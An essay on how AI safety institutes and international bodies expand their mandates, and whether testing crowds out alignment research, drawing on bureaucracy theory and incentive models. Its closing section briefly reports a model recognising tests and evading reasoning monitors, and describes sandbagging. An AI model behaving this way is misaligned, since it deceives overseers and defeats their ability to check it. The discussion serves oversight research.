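# Why AI safety institutes and international bodies widen their work, and whether hard research suffers

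## The bodies, their mandates and the question

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI systems, usually without power to regulate them. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and ten other countries have since founded similar bodies. Three much older international organisations have meanwhile expanded their existing AI work: the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and the ITU (International Telecommunication Union, also a UN agency).

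People have long suspected that when public bodies take on new work, their staff choose what is easy to show and easy to fund, and neglect what is difficult. In AI, the difficult work is research on whether powerful systems will do what people want, and on how anyone could tell. If the suspicion is right, an institute could become less useful for this research as it grows. But a larger institute might also fund difficult work that nobody else would. Scholars of bureaucracy have long studied how agencies acquire their tasks, and their research, though mostly not about AI, offers a way to decide between these two possibilities.

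### The national institutes

The UK AI Security Institute opened under Rishi Sunak's government as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in early 2025. The OECD's database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government unit that started work in April 2023, and to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. The institute is funded by taxpayers, and its website lists a budget of £66 million a financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers decide what the institute does and can change its tasks by announcement, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham did on 30 November 2026. The institute is to publish details of new international standards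 before the next G20 meeting, and its expertise is now open to other countries, the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute cannot compel anyone. It "is not a regulator", the MPs of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and it sees new models before release only because companies agree to show them. It lost that access in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

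The American counterpart has much less money, and it is less clear who controls it. The Biden administration created it inside the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary formally directs it, but the White House has a growing say. Reuters relayed a report that the Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the body and that three of its senior staff would report to them (*US AI testing agency officials to move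 to White House*, 2026). Congress could settle the matter by statute, and in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the institute into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The US institute, too, depends on voluntary agreements with the companies whose models it tests.

Japan, France, Canada, South Korea and Singapore are among the countries with smaller institutes. Each depends on its national government for its existence, money and instructions, and they generally cannot order a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that British officials often helped to set them up, and that several national institutes use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running tests. An international network links the institutes, but a member that wants a new task or a larger budget still has to ask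 its own government.

### The international organisations

The OECD has 38 member states, most of them rich. They pay annual dues, and some add voluntary money for particular projects. A Council of all the members approves the work, and a permanent secretariat carries it out. In May 2019 the Council adopted a Recommendation on AI, the first AI policy instrument agreed between governments, and members have revised it twice since. RTR, Austria's regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, lists the projects that have developed around it: a policy observatory, a database of national AI policies, a scheme for classifying AI systems, and a monitor that uses language models to sort news reports into AI incidents and hazards. None of this is binding, and members face no penalty for ignoring the Recommendation, which is part of the appeal. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), an overview of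 these agreements by the British research programme K4DD, points out that states adopt non-binding texts faster, join them more readily and adapt them more easily.

UNESCO's 194 member states meet every two years in a General Conference that sets the organisation's programme and budget. They pay compulsory contributions, and governments and other donors add voluntary funds, many of them earmarked for a purpose the donor chooses. UNESCO's main AI text is the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is also non-binding. UNESCO staff help governments apply it, partly through "readiness assessments" that they write with the country under review. K4DD ranks UNESCO as the most influential international body in this field, largely because so many states have signed up. The number of signatories is a weak measure of influence when signing obliges them to do nothing, though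 it does show how much of the world UNESCO can claim to speak to.

European states founded the ITU in 1865 because they needed common rules for telegraph lines. Member states still govern it, through a conference every four years that can change its basic texts, but companies and universities also join and pay fees. Its regulations on the use of radio frequencies are a binding treaty, but its AI standards are voluntary. It also runs the annual AI for Good summit and, with UNESCO, leads the working group that coordinates AI work across the UN. RTR describes the ITU's emphasis as the use of AI in telecommunications, "in line with its specific mandate". But AI for Good is meant to advance all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans.

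### Mandates, scope and creep

That gap between telecommunications and hunger is the difference between a mandate and an operational scope. A mandate is the set of tasks that a law, a charter, a minister or a group of member states has formally given a body. Operational scope is what the staff actually work on. A body can work far outside its mandate for years without objection, and it can have a mandate for something that no one on the staff has time to do.

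Mission creep is the growth of a body's work beyond its mandate or original purpose. Suppose a town library's job is to lend books. A librarian helps a visitor with a job application, others hear about it and ask for help, and two years later half the staff run a careers clinic while new books sit unshelved. A councillor who cares about the books will call this mission creep, but one who cares about the unemployed will approve. The term is a criticism, so anyone who uses it needs to argue that the growth was unwarranted. If the council then votes to make careers advice part of the library's job, the clinic falls within the mandate, and critics can object only that it departs from the library's original purpose.

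The same distinctions apply to Burnham's announcement. When a Prime Minister tells the UK institute to draft international standards, its mandate grows, and the staff who draft them are following instructions. An objector would have to argue that the work departs from the institute's original purpose. That is hard because the founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the task of building what is "needed to understand the risks of advanced AI and enable its governance", and very little AI policy work falls clearly outside that description. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to anchor a British industry of firms that check AI systems for customers, but they concede that this would go beyond its remit as a security research body and would need "a conscious political decision".

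Researchers in this field call the person who makes such a decision a principal, meaning anyone who delegates tasks to a body and can reward or punish it. Ministers, legislatures and member states are all principals. Most bodies have several. The US institute has at least the Commerce Secretary, the White House and Congress, who may want different things. Issue ownership is a looser idea. A body owns an issue when people widely see it as the natural one to handle the subject, so money, requests and attention go to it first, as they go to the World Health Organization in an epidemic. No international body owns AI as an issue. RTR's list of UN agencies with AI projects includes even the nuclear agency, which runs a platform called AI for Atoms, and the refugee agency, which uses AI to forecast where displaced people will go.

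Evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. Testers might set a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it completes. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. The two overlap. Counting completed exercises is fairly simple, but it is harder to find out whether a model would deceive its operators when it may have noticed that it is being tested. "Hard research" therefore covers most alignment work and the parts of evaluation that have no agreed standard, where even specialists struggle to tell good work from bad.

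### Three claims that need separate evidence

The suspicion about growing agencies combines three claims. The first is that these bodies expand. The second is that they prefer work that is visible and fundable. The third, which can be called displacement, is that hard research loses staff, money or attention because other work is better rewarded. People who believe one of these claims tend to believe all three, but none follows from the others.

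Suppose an institute spends £50 million a year, £10 million of it on alignment. Its minister doubles the budget and the director doubles every team. Alignment now gets £20 million, and hard research has lost nothing. Now suppose instead that all the extra £50 million goes to well-publicised testing. Alignment keeps its £10 million, but its share falls from a fifth to a tenth. Whether it has lost anything depends on how the new money would otherwise have been used. If the minister would have paid only for testing, alignment is no worse off. If the director could have spent some of the money on alignment but chose testing because it would look better in the annual report, testing has displaced alignment, even though the alignment budget wasn't cut.

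Alignment research can also slow without the budget showing it. Few people can do this research, and if half of an alignment team spends the year helping the testers, the work slows while its budget stays the same. Cavanaugh and Camilleri favour a wider role for the UK institute but still warn it against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call "its most critical asset".

Hard research can suffer even when an institute doesn't widen its work. The US institute has lost staff, and ABC News reports that it has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. If difficult work has shrunk there, lack of money and instability may explain it better than a preference for visible projects.

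The claim that the bodies expand is the easiest to check, by comparing their mandates, budgets and staff numbers over time. These comparisons need some caution, because a minister can announce a task that nobody carries out, and a body can change its name before its work changes.

Evidence that a body prefers visible work has to come from its staff's choices about what to propose, what to drop and how to spend money that came without instructions. Lists of publications and events are a poor guide by themselves, because two years of failed research may leave no record, while a summit always does. Outside demands also have to be separated from the staff's own preferences. Standards that must be ready for a G20 meeting are highly visible research, but the Prime Minister set that deadline, so it reveals little about what the institute's staff would have done with the time.

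Displacement is the hardest to establish. It requires several years of figures on staff and spending by research area, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Published figures are rarely that detailed. The UK institute's website lists seven examples of its research areas, from cyber misuse to alignment, but does not break down the £66 million by area. The Prime Minister's Office gives a single figure of £500 million in new money for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. In the United States there is now even less evidence, because the institute has stopped publishing its research, and it is difficult to tell from outside whether the work has stopped too.

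Theory can fill some of these gaps by suggesting what to expect of a body with given incentives, but most of it comes from the study of other agencies, such as forest services, drug regulators and development banks. A drug regulator can keep a product off the market, so companies need its goodwill, whereas the AI institutes largely depend on the goodwill of the companies. AI companies are not principals, since they delegate nothing, but they can hurt an institute by withholding a model about as badly as a minister could by cutting its budget. Many of the UK institute's staff also came from AI companies and took lower pay to do so, and a theory about officials who spend their whole careers in one agency may predict their behaviour badly. The OECD, UNESCO and the ITU have permanent secretariats and have bargained over budgets for decades. They are closer to the organisations the theorists had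 in mind, so the theory needs less adjustment for them.

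## Why public agencies seek money, autonomy and reputation

Theories of bureaucracy mostly start from what the people running an agency want. Economists proposed money, the simplest answer, and developed it in the most detail. Other writers have proposed territory, independence, interesting work and reputation. These answers lead to different guesses about how the director of an AI institute would respond to a new task, an unwelcome task, or a research problem that may take ten years.

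### Niskanen's budget-maximising agency

*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, a 1968 paper by the economist William Niskanen, listed what a senior official might want: salary, perks, public reputation, power, jobs to hand out, and an agency that is easy to run and change. Niskanen argued that all of these grow with the agency's total budget, so an observer can treat the official as seeking the largest budget possible. This holds even for public-spirited officials, because they need money to change things. His 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, built a full theory on this assumption and concluded that most agencies are too large and grow too fast.

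In the model, an agency delivers a quantity of output, Q, to a sponsor, which is Niskanen's word for the principal that pays. The sponsor pays a lump sum for the whole output, and the most it would pay is

B(Q) = aQ − bQ²

Producing that output costs the agency at least

C(Q) = cQ + dQ²

All four constants are positive. The first unit is worth about a to the sponsor, and b sets how quickly further units lose value. The first unit costs about c, and d sets how quickly further units become more expensive.

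The sponsor doesn't know the agency's costs, C. In the bargaining described in Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), the sponsor reveals the most it would pay for each quantity of output, and the head of the agency picks any one of those combinations of output and budget. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that the agency can do this by exaggerating what any smaller output would cost, so the sponsor never sees a cheaper option worth having.

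The head wants the largest B that still covers C. If costs are high, that is the output at which the budget only just pays the bills:

aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², so Q = (a − c)/(b + d)

At the efficient output, one more unit would cost exactly as much as it is worth:

a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, so Q = (a − c)/2(b + d)

The budget-maximising agency therefore produces twice the efficient amount.

Suppose a unit is a test of one AI model and money is in thousands of pounds, with a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1. The efficient number of tests is 80/4, or 20. They are worth £1.6 million to the minister and cost £800,000, a gain of £800,000. A budget-maximising director promises 80/2, or 40 tests. These are worth £2.4 million and cost £2.4 million, so the minister gains nothing from having the institute. The fortieth test costs about £100,000 and is worth about £20,000. The institute carries out too many tests,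 but an auditor looking for waste would find none because it carries out each one as cheaply as it can.

The cost constraint stops binding when the agency can cover its costs at Q = a/2b, the output for which the sponsor would pay the most in total. In the example, that output is 50 tests, for which the minister would pay £2.5 million. The director cannot promise 50 tests because they would cost £3.5 million. If better software cuts d to 0.2, they would cost only £1.5 million. The director would then promise 50, since promising more would shrink the budget, and would have £1 million left over.

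Miller and Moe assume the agency wastes this spare money, for instance on unnecessary staff. A director could equally spend it on alignment research that the minister would never have bought. So an institute that exploits its sponsor might do more hard research than one whose minister pays only for what each test costs. Niskanen expected new agencies to watch their costs closely, and agencies facing a rapid rise in demand not to care about them. The UK institute is new and faces rapidly rising demand, so his predictions conflict and we can't use them to tell which kind of institute it is.

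Niskanen also expected officials to spend much of their time promoting demand for what they produce. A budget-maximising director would publicise the institute's findings and accept any task that brought in more money than it cost. But his model covers agencies with only one kind of output, and he left those with several to later work. To predict that testing will squeeze out alignment research, we must also assume that ministers pay more readily for results they can measure. Economists treat that separately, as the multitask problem.

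### Tests of budget maximising

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the sponsor hides nothing from the agency and does not bargain. Niskanen defended this by arguing that legislators leave the decision to committees that like the agency and offer the full legislature a single budget to accept or reject. Miller and Moe reply that research on budgeting had found appropriations committees to be frugal, and that if friendly committees do cause the overspending, the legislature deserves much of the blame. *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (Conybeare 1984) shows that Niskanen's result holds only if the agency can extract the full value of every unit of output from its sponsor. An agency with less bargaining power may produce less than a private industry would.

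A minister's position is between these cases. Several national institutes run the same testing software, so a minister could ask what similar work costs abroad, but few people outside the field could tell whether the comparison was fair.

One statistical test of the budget-maximising model measures how strongly demand for public services responds to their price. Under the model, an agency never produces so much that its total budget starts to shrink, so a 1 per cent rise in the price of each unit should cut the quantity demanded by at least 1 per cent. (At 40 tests in the example above, the cut would be 1.5 per cent.) Conybeare cites a survey by McGuire in which only six of 19 such estimates, drawn from three studies, were above 1 per cent. Taken literally, most of these agencies could have got more money by producing less. McGuire pointed out that most of the studies concerned local governments,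 where sponsors know more about costs and have more say in budget decisions. The survey is therefore strong evidence against the model for town councils but weaker evidence against it for an AI institute, because ministers know unusually little about what good AI work should cost.

In his own test, published in 1975, Niskanen compared merged agencies with separate ones. In some cases the merged agencies received larger budgets than they would have had apart, which he took as a sign that larger agencies have more power. This finding doesn't show that the agencies produced too much.

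Studies of government growth support his argument even less. Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites an estimate that rising public demand explains only about half of public-sector growth. Ambitious officials may account for some of the rest, but so may other factors the estimate left out.

*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (Dolan, 2002) compared the spending preferences of senior executives in the US federal government with those of the general public. Government Executive (2002) reports that the executives wanted to spend more than the public did on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 per cent of the public wanted higher spending, against fewer than 10 per cent of the executives. These officials clearly don't favour big government across the board, but that doesn't show what they want for their own offices. Someone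 can think the country spends too much on pensions and still want a larger budget for their own office. The same limitation applies to research on how officials vote and what policies they support, which is covered in two chapters of Blais and Dion's collection *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991).

By 1975 Niskanen had revised his theory to give officials a more complicated set of aims, and in a 1996 reassessment he called the book's general framework clearly incomplete. It is still plausible that most directors would rather have more money than less, and that a sponsor who can't judge costs will sometimes overpay. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that agencies generally maximize their budgets.

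### Downs and the defence of territory

A director with a large budget still has reason to worry if another agency is about to take over the work. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs argued that every agency tries to "stake out, defend, and expand" a territory of policy related to its function. The borders between territories are unclear because agencies' work overlaps. Downs thought fights over them were often rational, even if they can look petty, because one agency's decisions can upset another's plans. Some agencies avoid these fights by keeping their own policies too narrow, and others by ignoring their neighbours.

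Responsibility for AI is mostly unsettled among public bodies, so Downs's reasoning suggests that an institute would accept a task close to its existing work, even without new money, to stop another body from taking it. The institute would be more wary of a task that a stronger department already regarded as its own.

His account of how agencies age bears more directly on research. He distinguished "climbers", who want power, income and prestige, from "conservers", who want security and a quiet life, and "zealots", who are devoted to a fairly narrow cause. Zealots start some agencies, and powerful outsiders create others from nothing. Agencies rarely die, and as they grow older, their staff write more rules, care more about preserving the organisation than about doing its job well, and widen the range of its functions.

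Ministers created the UK institute, but many of its researchers took a pay cut to work on AI risk, as a zealot in Downs's sense would. On his account, hard research would become more vulnerable as these people left and officials with more ordinary ambitions replaced them.

Downs also proposed as a law that requests for free services always rise until they use up the agency's capacity. The agency then rations its help through delays, long forms or favours asked in return. Britain has just opened its institute's expertise to other countries. If the help is free, Downs would expect requests to grow until they take up all the staff time on offer, unless somebody reserves some of it for research.

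Downs listed these ideas as hypotheses, with a few illustrations and no data. They are plausible and specific enough to test, but there is less evidence for them than the word "law" implies.

### Wilson on autonomy and unwanted tasks

Niskanen and Downs both expected agencies to grow when they could, but James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, collected cases of agencies that didn't want to. He thought agencies most want autonomy, meaning undisputed control of a policy area. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, quotes Wilson's description of highly autonomous agencies as having "few or no bureaucratic rivals" and few political constraints from above. Growth can reduce autonomy because, as Ellison points out, new responsibilities bring more supervision from legislators and more interest groups to satisfy.

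J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI, didn't want it to enforce drug laws because agents would have had to go undercover among criminals, and he feared the corruption and scandal that might follow. The Department of Agriculture tried for years to give away the food stamp programme, because its staff saw their business as farming and regarded food stamps as welfare. Food stamps made up two-thirds of the department's budget, according to a review of Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) by the policy consultant who writes as davekasten. In another of Wilson's examples, the armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon.

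A strict budget maximiser would have done none of this. Wilson chose his cases, so they can't show how often agencies turn down money, but they show that some will give up a lot of it to avoid work they see as wrong for them. The food stamp case also shows that an agency can't always choose its work, because the department's principals kept refusing its requests to lose the programme.

Enforcement might be the task an AI institute would least want, because punishing AI companies would risk the access to models that they grant voluntarily. Certifying products could be nearly as unwelcome, since the institute would take the blame when an approved system failed. Wilson's reasoning suggests that a director would resist both tasks, even if they came with generous funding.

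Whether hard research suffers depends on what the staff regard as their real job. Ellison describes how the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and maintains American water projects, responded to a major environmental law of 1969. It adopted environmental goals, set up new offices and let citizens take part in its decisions, but its central task was still to develop water resources. By analogy, alignment research could survive a new name and a new minister if the staff see it as the reason the institute exists. If they see themselves as testers, a mandate for alignment research may lead them to set up an alignment office but do little of the research.

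Wilson also saw that having to record results can distort work. According to davekasten's summary, inspectors at the US workplace safety agency concentrated on minor safety violations that were easy to write up and neglected health hazards that mattered more but were harder to measure. A strong sense of mission may therefore not prevent this if staff have to account for their time in countable results. Wilson doubted that anything worth calling organisation theory would ever exist, and would probably have distrusted any firm prediction drawn from his cases.

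### Dunleavy on the people at the top

Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, asked why the people who run an agency should care about its budget. In his bureau-shaping model, senior officials gain little from money that passes through their agency to contractors or the public. They prefer interesting policy work in a small unit close to political power, and they try to hand routine work to someone else.

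Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, argues that Niskanen uses "budget" in two senses. Niskanen mostly means the money an agency spends on its own activities when he explains how officials behave, but usually means the whole programme, including money that goes to other public bodies, when he explains why government grows. An official might fight for the agency's own money and hardly care about the rest. Dunleavy also argues that an official, like a voter, has only a small chance of changing the result, so campaigning for a larger budget may not be worth the effort.

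He supports the argument with figures on British council architects. In 1966–67, at the height of the public housing boom, they designed only half of the new homes, and private firms designed the rest. By 1973 the programme had halved in size and the council architects' share had risen to 75 per cent. Birmingham's council architects spent the late 1960s drafting and supervising contracts, but by the mid-1970s they were again designing most of the city's council housing. The architects were not senior officials, whose preferences are central to the model, but the smaller programme gave them better jobs, which shows that cuts can suit an agency's staff.

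Dunleavy's reasoning suggests that the leaders of an AI institute would welcome negotiations with AI companies or work on international standards, and would contract out routine testing. It is less clear what his reasoning implies for alignment research, which is interesting but involves little contact with ministers. Leaders who came from research might keep it in-house, while career policy officials might pay universities to do it. Those grants wouldn't necessarily mean that hard research had been displaced, so a measure of an institute's hard research should count grants as well as staff.

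### Carpenter on reputation

Daniel Carpenter, an American political scientist known for his work on the US Food and Drug Administration, explains agencies' behaviour by their reputations. He defines reputation as what outsiders believe about an agency's particular abilities and character. An agency has several audiences. Politicians may want quick results, scientists want sound methods, and the companies it deals with want fair procedures. Officials can rarely satisfy them all, so they have to decide whose opinion matters most.

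A good reputation can protect an agency when the officials it answers to turn against it. Ellison recounts how the Reagan administration cut the budget and staff of the Environmental Protection Agency in the 1980s. Public support for the agency surged, and the pressure eventually reversed the administration's policy. Expertise also helps, because politicians cannot easily challenge the findings of scientists and engineers. An AI institute has less public support than an agency that people associate with clean air, but its technical reputation could protect it in the same way.

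Unlike the other theories, Carpenter's suggests that an institute might protect hard research for the sake of its reputation among specialists. Institutes need something other than pay to attract good researchers, and difficult work that other specialists admire may well attract them. A director who cut that work to please a minister might soon struggle to staff the tests the minister wanted. But the same concern for reputation could make a director avoid research that is likely to fail, or delay publishing a finding that might publicly be proved wrong. The effect on hard research depends largely on whether the specialists who follow an institute's work can influence its funding and recruitment.

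### What to look for

If a director turns down a well-funded task, that is evidence against Niskanen's theory and for Wilson's. If the director takes on an unfunded task just as a rival is about to claim it, Downs's theory explains the choice better. The table applies each theory to a national AI institute. International secretariats, such as the OECD's, answer to many governments, and scholars have separate theories about them.

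| What officials seek | New tasks | Refused tasks | Hard research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (Niskanen) | Any that bring in more money than they cost | Those that lose money | Survives if the sponsor values it or there is money to spare |
| Territory (Downs) | Those near the institute's existing work, even unfunded | Those that a stronger department already claims | Safest while the founding researchers remain |
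| Autonomy (Wilson) | Those that fit the staff's idea of their job | Those that bring blame, enemies or closer supervision | Protected if staff see it as their central task |
| Interesting work (Dunleavy) | Policy work close to ministers | Routine work, which goes to contractors | Stays in-house under leaders from research; otherwise goes out as grants |
| Reputation (Carpenter) | Those that impress the audiences that matter most | Those that risk a public failure | Does well if the institute needs researchers' respect |

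## Why measurable work crowds out work that is hard to judge

Niskanen's model has a single output, so it can't show how an agency will divide its time between testing and alignment research. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, rewarding those tasks can leave the employer worse off than paying a flat wage. How much this multitask problem matters for an AI institute depends on whether running tests makes hard research more difficult or easier for the staff.

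### Rewards that redirect effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Some reformers hoped this would make teachers work harder. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Older economic models of incentives couldn't capture the critics' point because each worker in them had only one task. The main drawback of a bonus in those models was that it made the worker's income depend partly on luck. When a worker has two tasks, a bonus for one can also draw attention away from the other.

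The paper's clearest example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder ignores these entirely. An hour of work is equally tiring on either part of the job. If the owner offers a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on detail costs the builder money, so the builder spends no time on it. Under a flat wage, the builder has no reason to favour either part and is willing to divide the day as the owner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a flat wage still gets some effort. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind taking risks.

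Some patterns in private business fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research that found electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure and to use outside representatives elsewhere. In fast food, a franchise owner keeps at least 90 per cent of any extra sales revenue, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned store typically gets no explicit bonus. That makes sense if a bonus would lead the manager to neglect things that are hard to measure, such as the store's long-term value.

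The scientists at an AI institute are on salaries, like the builder on a flat wage. But if next year's budget depends on what ministers have seen this year, their director has something close to a bonus for visible work, and can pass that incentive on to the scientists by deciding who works on what. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to piece rates and commissions over short periods, so applying it to a whole agency goes well beyond the use they had in mind.

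### A worked example

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, illustrates the argument. An institute divides its effort between visible output such as model tests, t₁, and hard research, t₂. The effort costs

C = (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + γt₁t₂

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of either task is harder than the one before. The constant γ (gamma), between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. If γ is positive, testing makes research harder, for instance because both need the same people. If it is negative, testing makes research easier.

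The staff get a satisfaction of 1 from each unit of either task. Ministers and the public add a reward of α (alpha) for each unit of testing and nothing for research, which they can't judge. The institute maximises

(1 + α)t₁ + t₂ − C

At the best choice, the last unit of each task brings in exactly what it costs:

1 + α = t₁ + γt₂ and 1 = t₂ + γt₁

Solving these two equations gives

t₁ = (1 + α − γ)/(1 − γ²) and t₂ = (1 − γ(1 + α))/(1 − γ²)

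| Effect of testing on research | Effort | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competes (γ = 0.5) | Testing | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| | Hard research | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| None (γ = 0) | Testing | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| | Hard research | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Helps (γ = −0.5) | Testing | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| | Hard research | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, a reward of 1 triples testing and eliminates research, even though nobody ordered a cut and the staff care as much about research as before. Total effort rises by half, so the institute looks busier and more productive from outside. The same reward leaves research unchanged when the tasks don't affect each other, and increases it by a third when testing helps research.

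Each extra unit of reward for testing changes hard research by −γ/(1 − γ²), whatever the staff's own motivation. Suppose they care twice as much about research as about testing. With γ at 0.5 and no outside reward, they do 2 units of research and no testing. A reward of 1 for testing cuts research to 1.33, the same loss of 0.67 as before. Downs's zealots would start with more research and keep doing some of it for longer as the reward rises, but it would still decline.

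A well-informed sponsor would take this into account when setting the reward. Let a unit of testing be worth B₁ to the sponsor and a unit of hard research B₂. If we ignore risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes

α = B₁ − γB₂

If research is worth 2 and testing 1, the best reward is zero when γ is 0.5, and 2 when γ is −0.5. A minister with fixed priorities should reward testing generously or not at all, depending on whether doing one task makes the other easier or harder for staff. Test results and alignment research may well be more useful to the public together than apart, but that doesn't protect the research if the same people have to produce both.

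### Whether testing competes with research

For a small team in a single year, γ is probably positive. The people who can design an experiment on deception are often the ones needed for testing, and a company that shares a model before release will want the results before launch. But testing can also help research. Testers see models that outsiders can't, researchers may find their next question in a strange result, and software written for tests can also run experiments. The effect depends largely on the kind of test. Designing a new test for deception is close to alignment research, but an alignment researcher learns little from running a standard set of hacking exercises on the tenth model of the year.

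Tasks that compete this year may support each other over five years, because an institute that wins money through testing can hire more researchers. This works only if the director spends the money on research and enough qualified people want the jobs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and offer strong rewards only to the first. An institute could separate its testers from its alignment researchers in this way. The separation would do little to protect alignment research if a director under pressure for results could still move researchers to the testing team whenever a deadline approached.

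### Many missions and vague ones

Officials rarely earn large bonuses, but they care about their next job. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1994) discusses officials who hope for promotion, reappointment or work in the private sector. In models of such career concerns, people work hard because good results persuade outsiders that they are able. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) applies this idea to government agencies and finds that several missions weaken officials' incentives. Vague missions weaken them further, because outsiders don't know what the agency was trying to do.

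The director of a body with one task gets the credit if the body does it well. But if the body has six tasks, and succeeds at three and fails at three, outsiders learn little about the director's ability. They learn even less if they can't tell which tasks the director was seriously pursuing.

Extra missions make officials less inclined to exert themselves at all, whereas the reward for testing in the worked example moved effort away from research. A body with a broad and vague mandate could suffer from both problems. The UK institute's founding task of enabling the governance of advanced AI is vague in this sense, and the new work on international standards adds another mission.

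Dewatripont and colleagues also found that agencies with many missions receive less autonomy, and Wilson thought autonomy was what agencies wanted most. But they concluded that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission and that specialisation strengthens its officials' incentives. Many of an AI institute's staff already belong to a profession outside government, and their next job may depend on what others in that profession think of them. Like the concern for reputation that Carpenter described, this incentive protects hard research only as far as other scientists can recognise good work.

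### Wilson's four kinds of agency

In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson sorted agencies by two things: whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its results. In a production agency, such as a tax office, they can observe both. A peacetime army is a procedural agency, because commanders can watch soldiers train but can't know whether the training would win a war. In wartime it becomes more like a craft agency, because commanders can't see much of what soldiers do but can see whether they captured a position. Police patrols and schools are coping agencies, where managers can't observe either the work or its results very well. Wilson expected managers there to concentrate on whatever they could measure, even if other work mattered more.

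An AI institute does several of these kinds of work. Routine testing is mostly procedural. A manager can count the tests and check that the staff followed the method, but can't easily tell whether the tests made anyone safer. Much alignment research is closer to coping. A manager can see that a researcher has spent six months on an experiment that failed, but may be unable to tell whether the idea was bad, the researcher was careless, or the failure ruled out something important.

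In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (1993), Wilson later recommended that efforts to develop better performance measures for such agencies start with private schools, colleges and hospitals, which have similar difficulties. The comparison is limited for an AI institute because parents who can't measure good teaching can still compare schools and move their child, whereas a minister usually has only one national institute to fund. Tirole lists this lack of comparison, along with unmeasurable goals and the number of principals, among the features that make government incentives hard to design.

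### The problems that are hardest to judge

Most tests of AI behaviour depend on the assumption that a model behaves much the same way when nobody is testing it. That assumption is becoming less safe. According to passages from OpenAI's safety report quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor, it may have improved or may just have recognised more of the tests. A minister who sees only the lower rate of misbehaviour can't tell which, and often the testers can't be sure either.

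Tests of ability are also limited because they show only what a model did under certain conditions, which may be less than it can do. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 chose between research proposals and agreed with the experts 48 per cent of the time at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest. Reversing the order of the same two proposals also changed some models' probability estimates by up to 25 percentage points. These differences can arise without any intention to deceive, and a model that deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, would be harder to catch. If an institute reports finding no dangerous ability, the model may be harmless or the institute may not have looked hard enough. Finding out which is true can take months and produce nothing to publish.

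Another problem is how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Someone who can't follow a proof can't check it by reading it, and AI systems may soon produce research that their supervisors can't follow either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that handing such research to AI can be dangerous, because flawed human judgement lets mistakes go unnoticed. Researchers can study the problem on a small scale by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this research problem to AI agents, which outperformed human researchers. However, experimenters can check the stronger model's answers themselves in these small-scale studies, which they couldn't do with a system more capable than every available expert.

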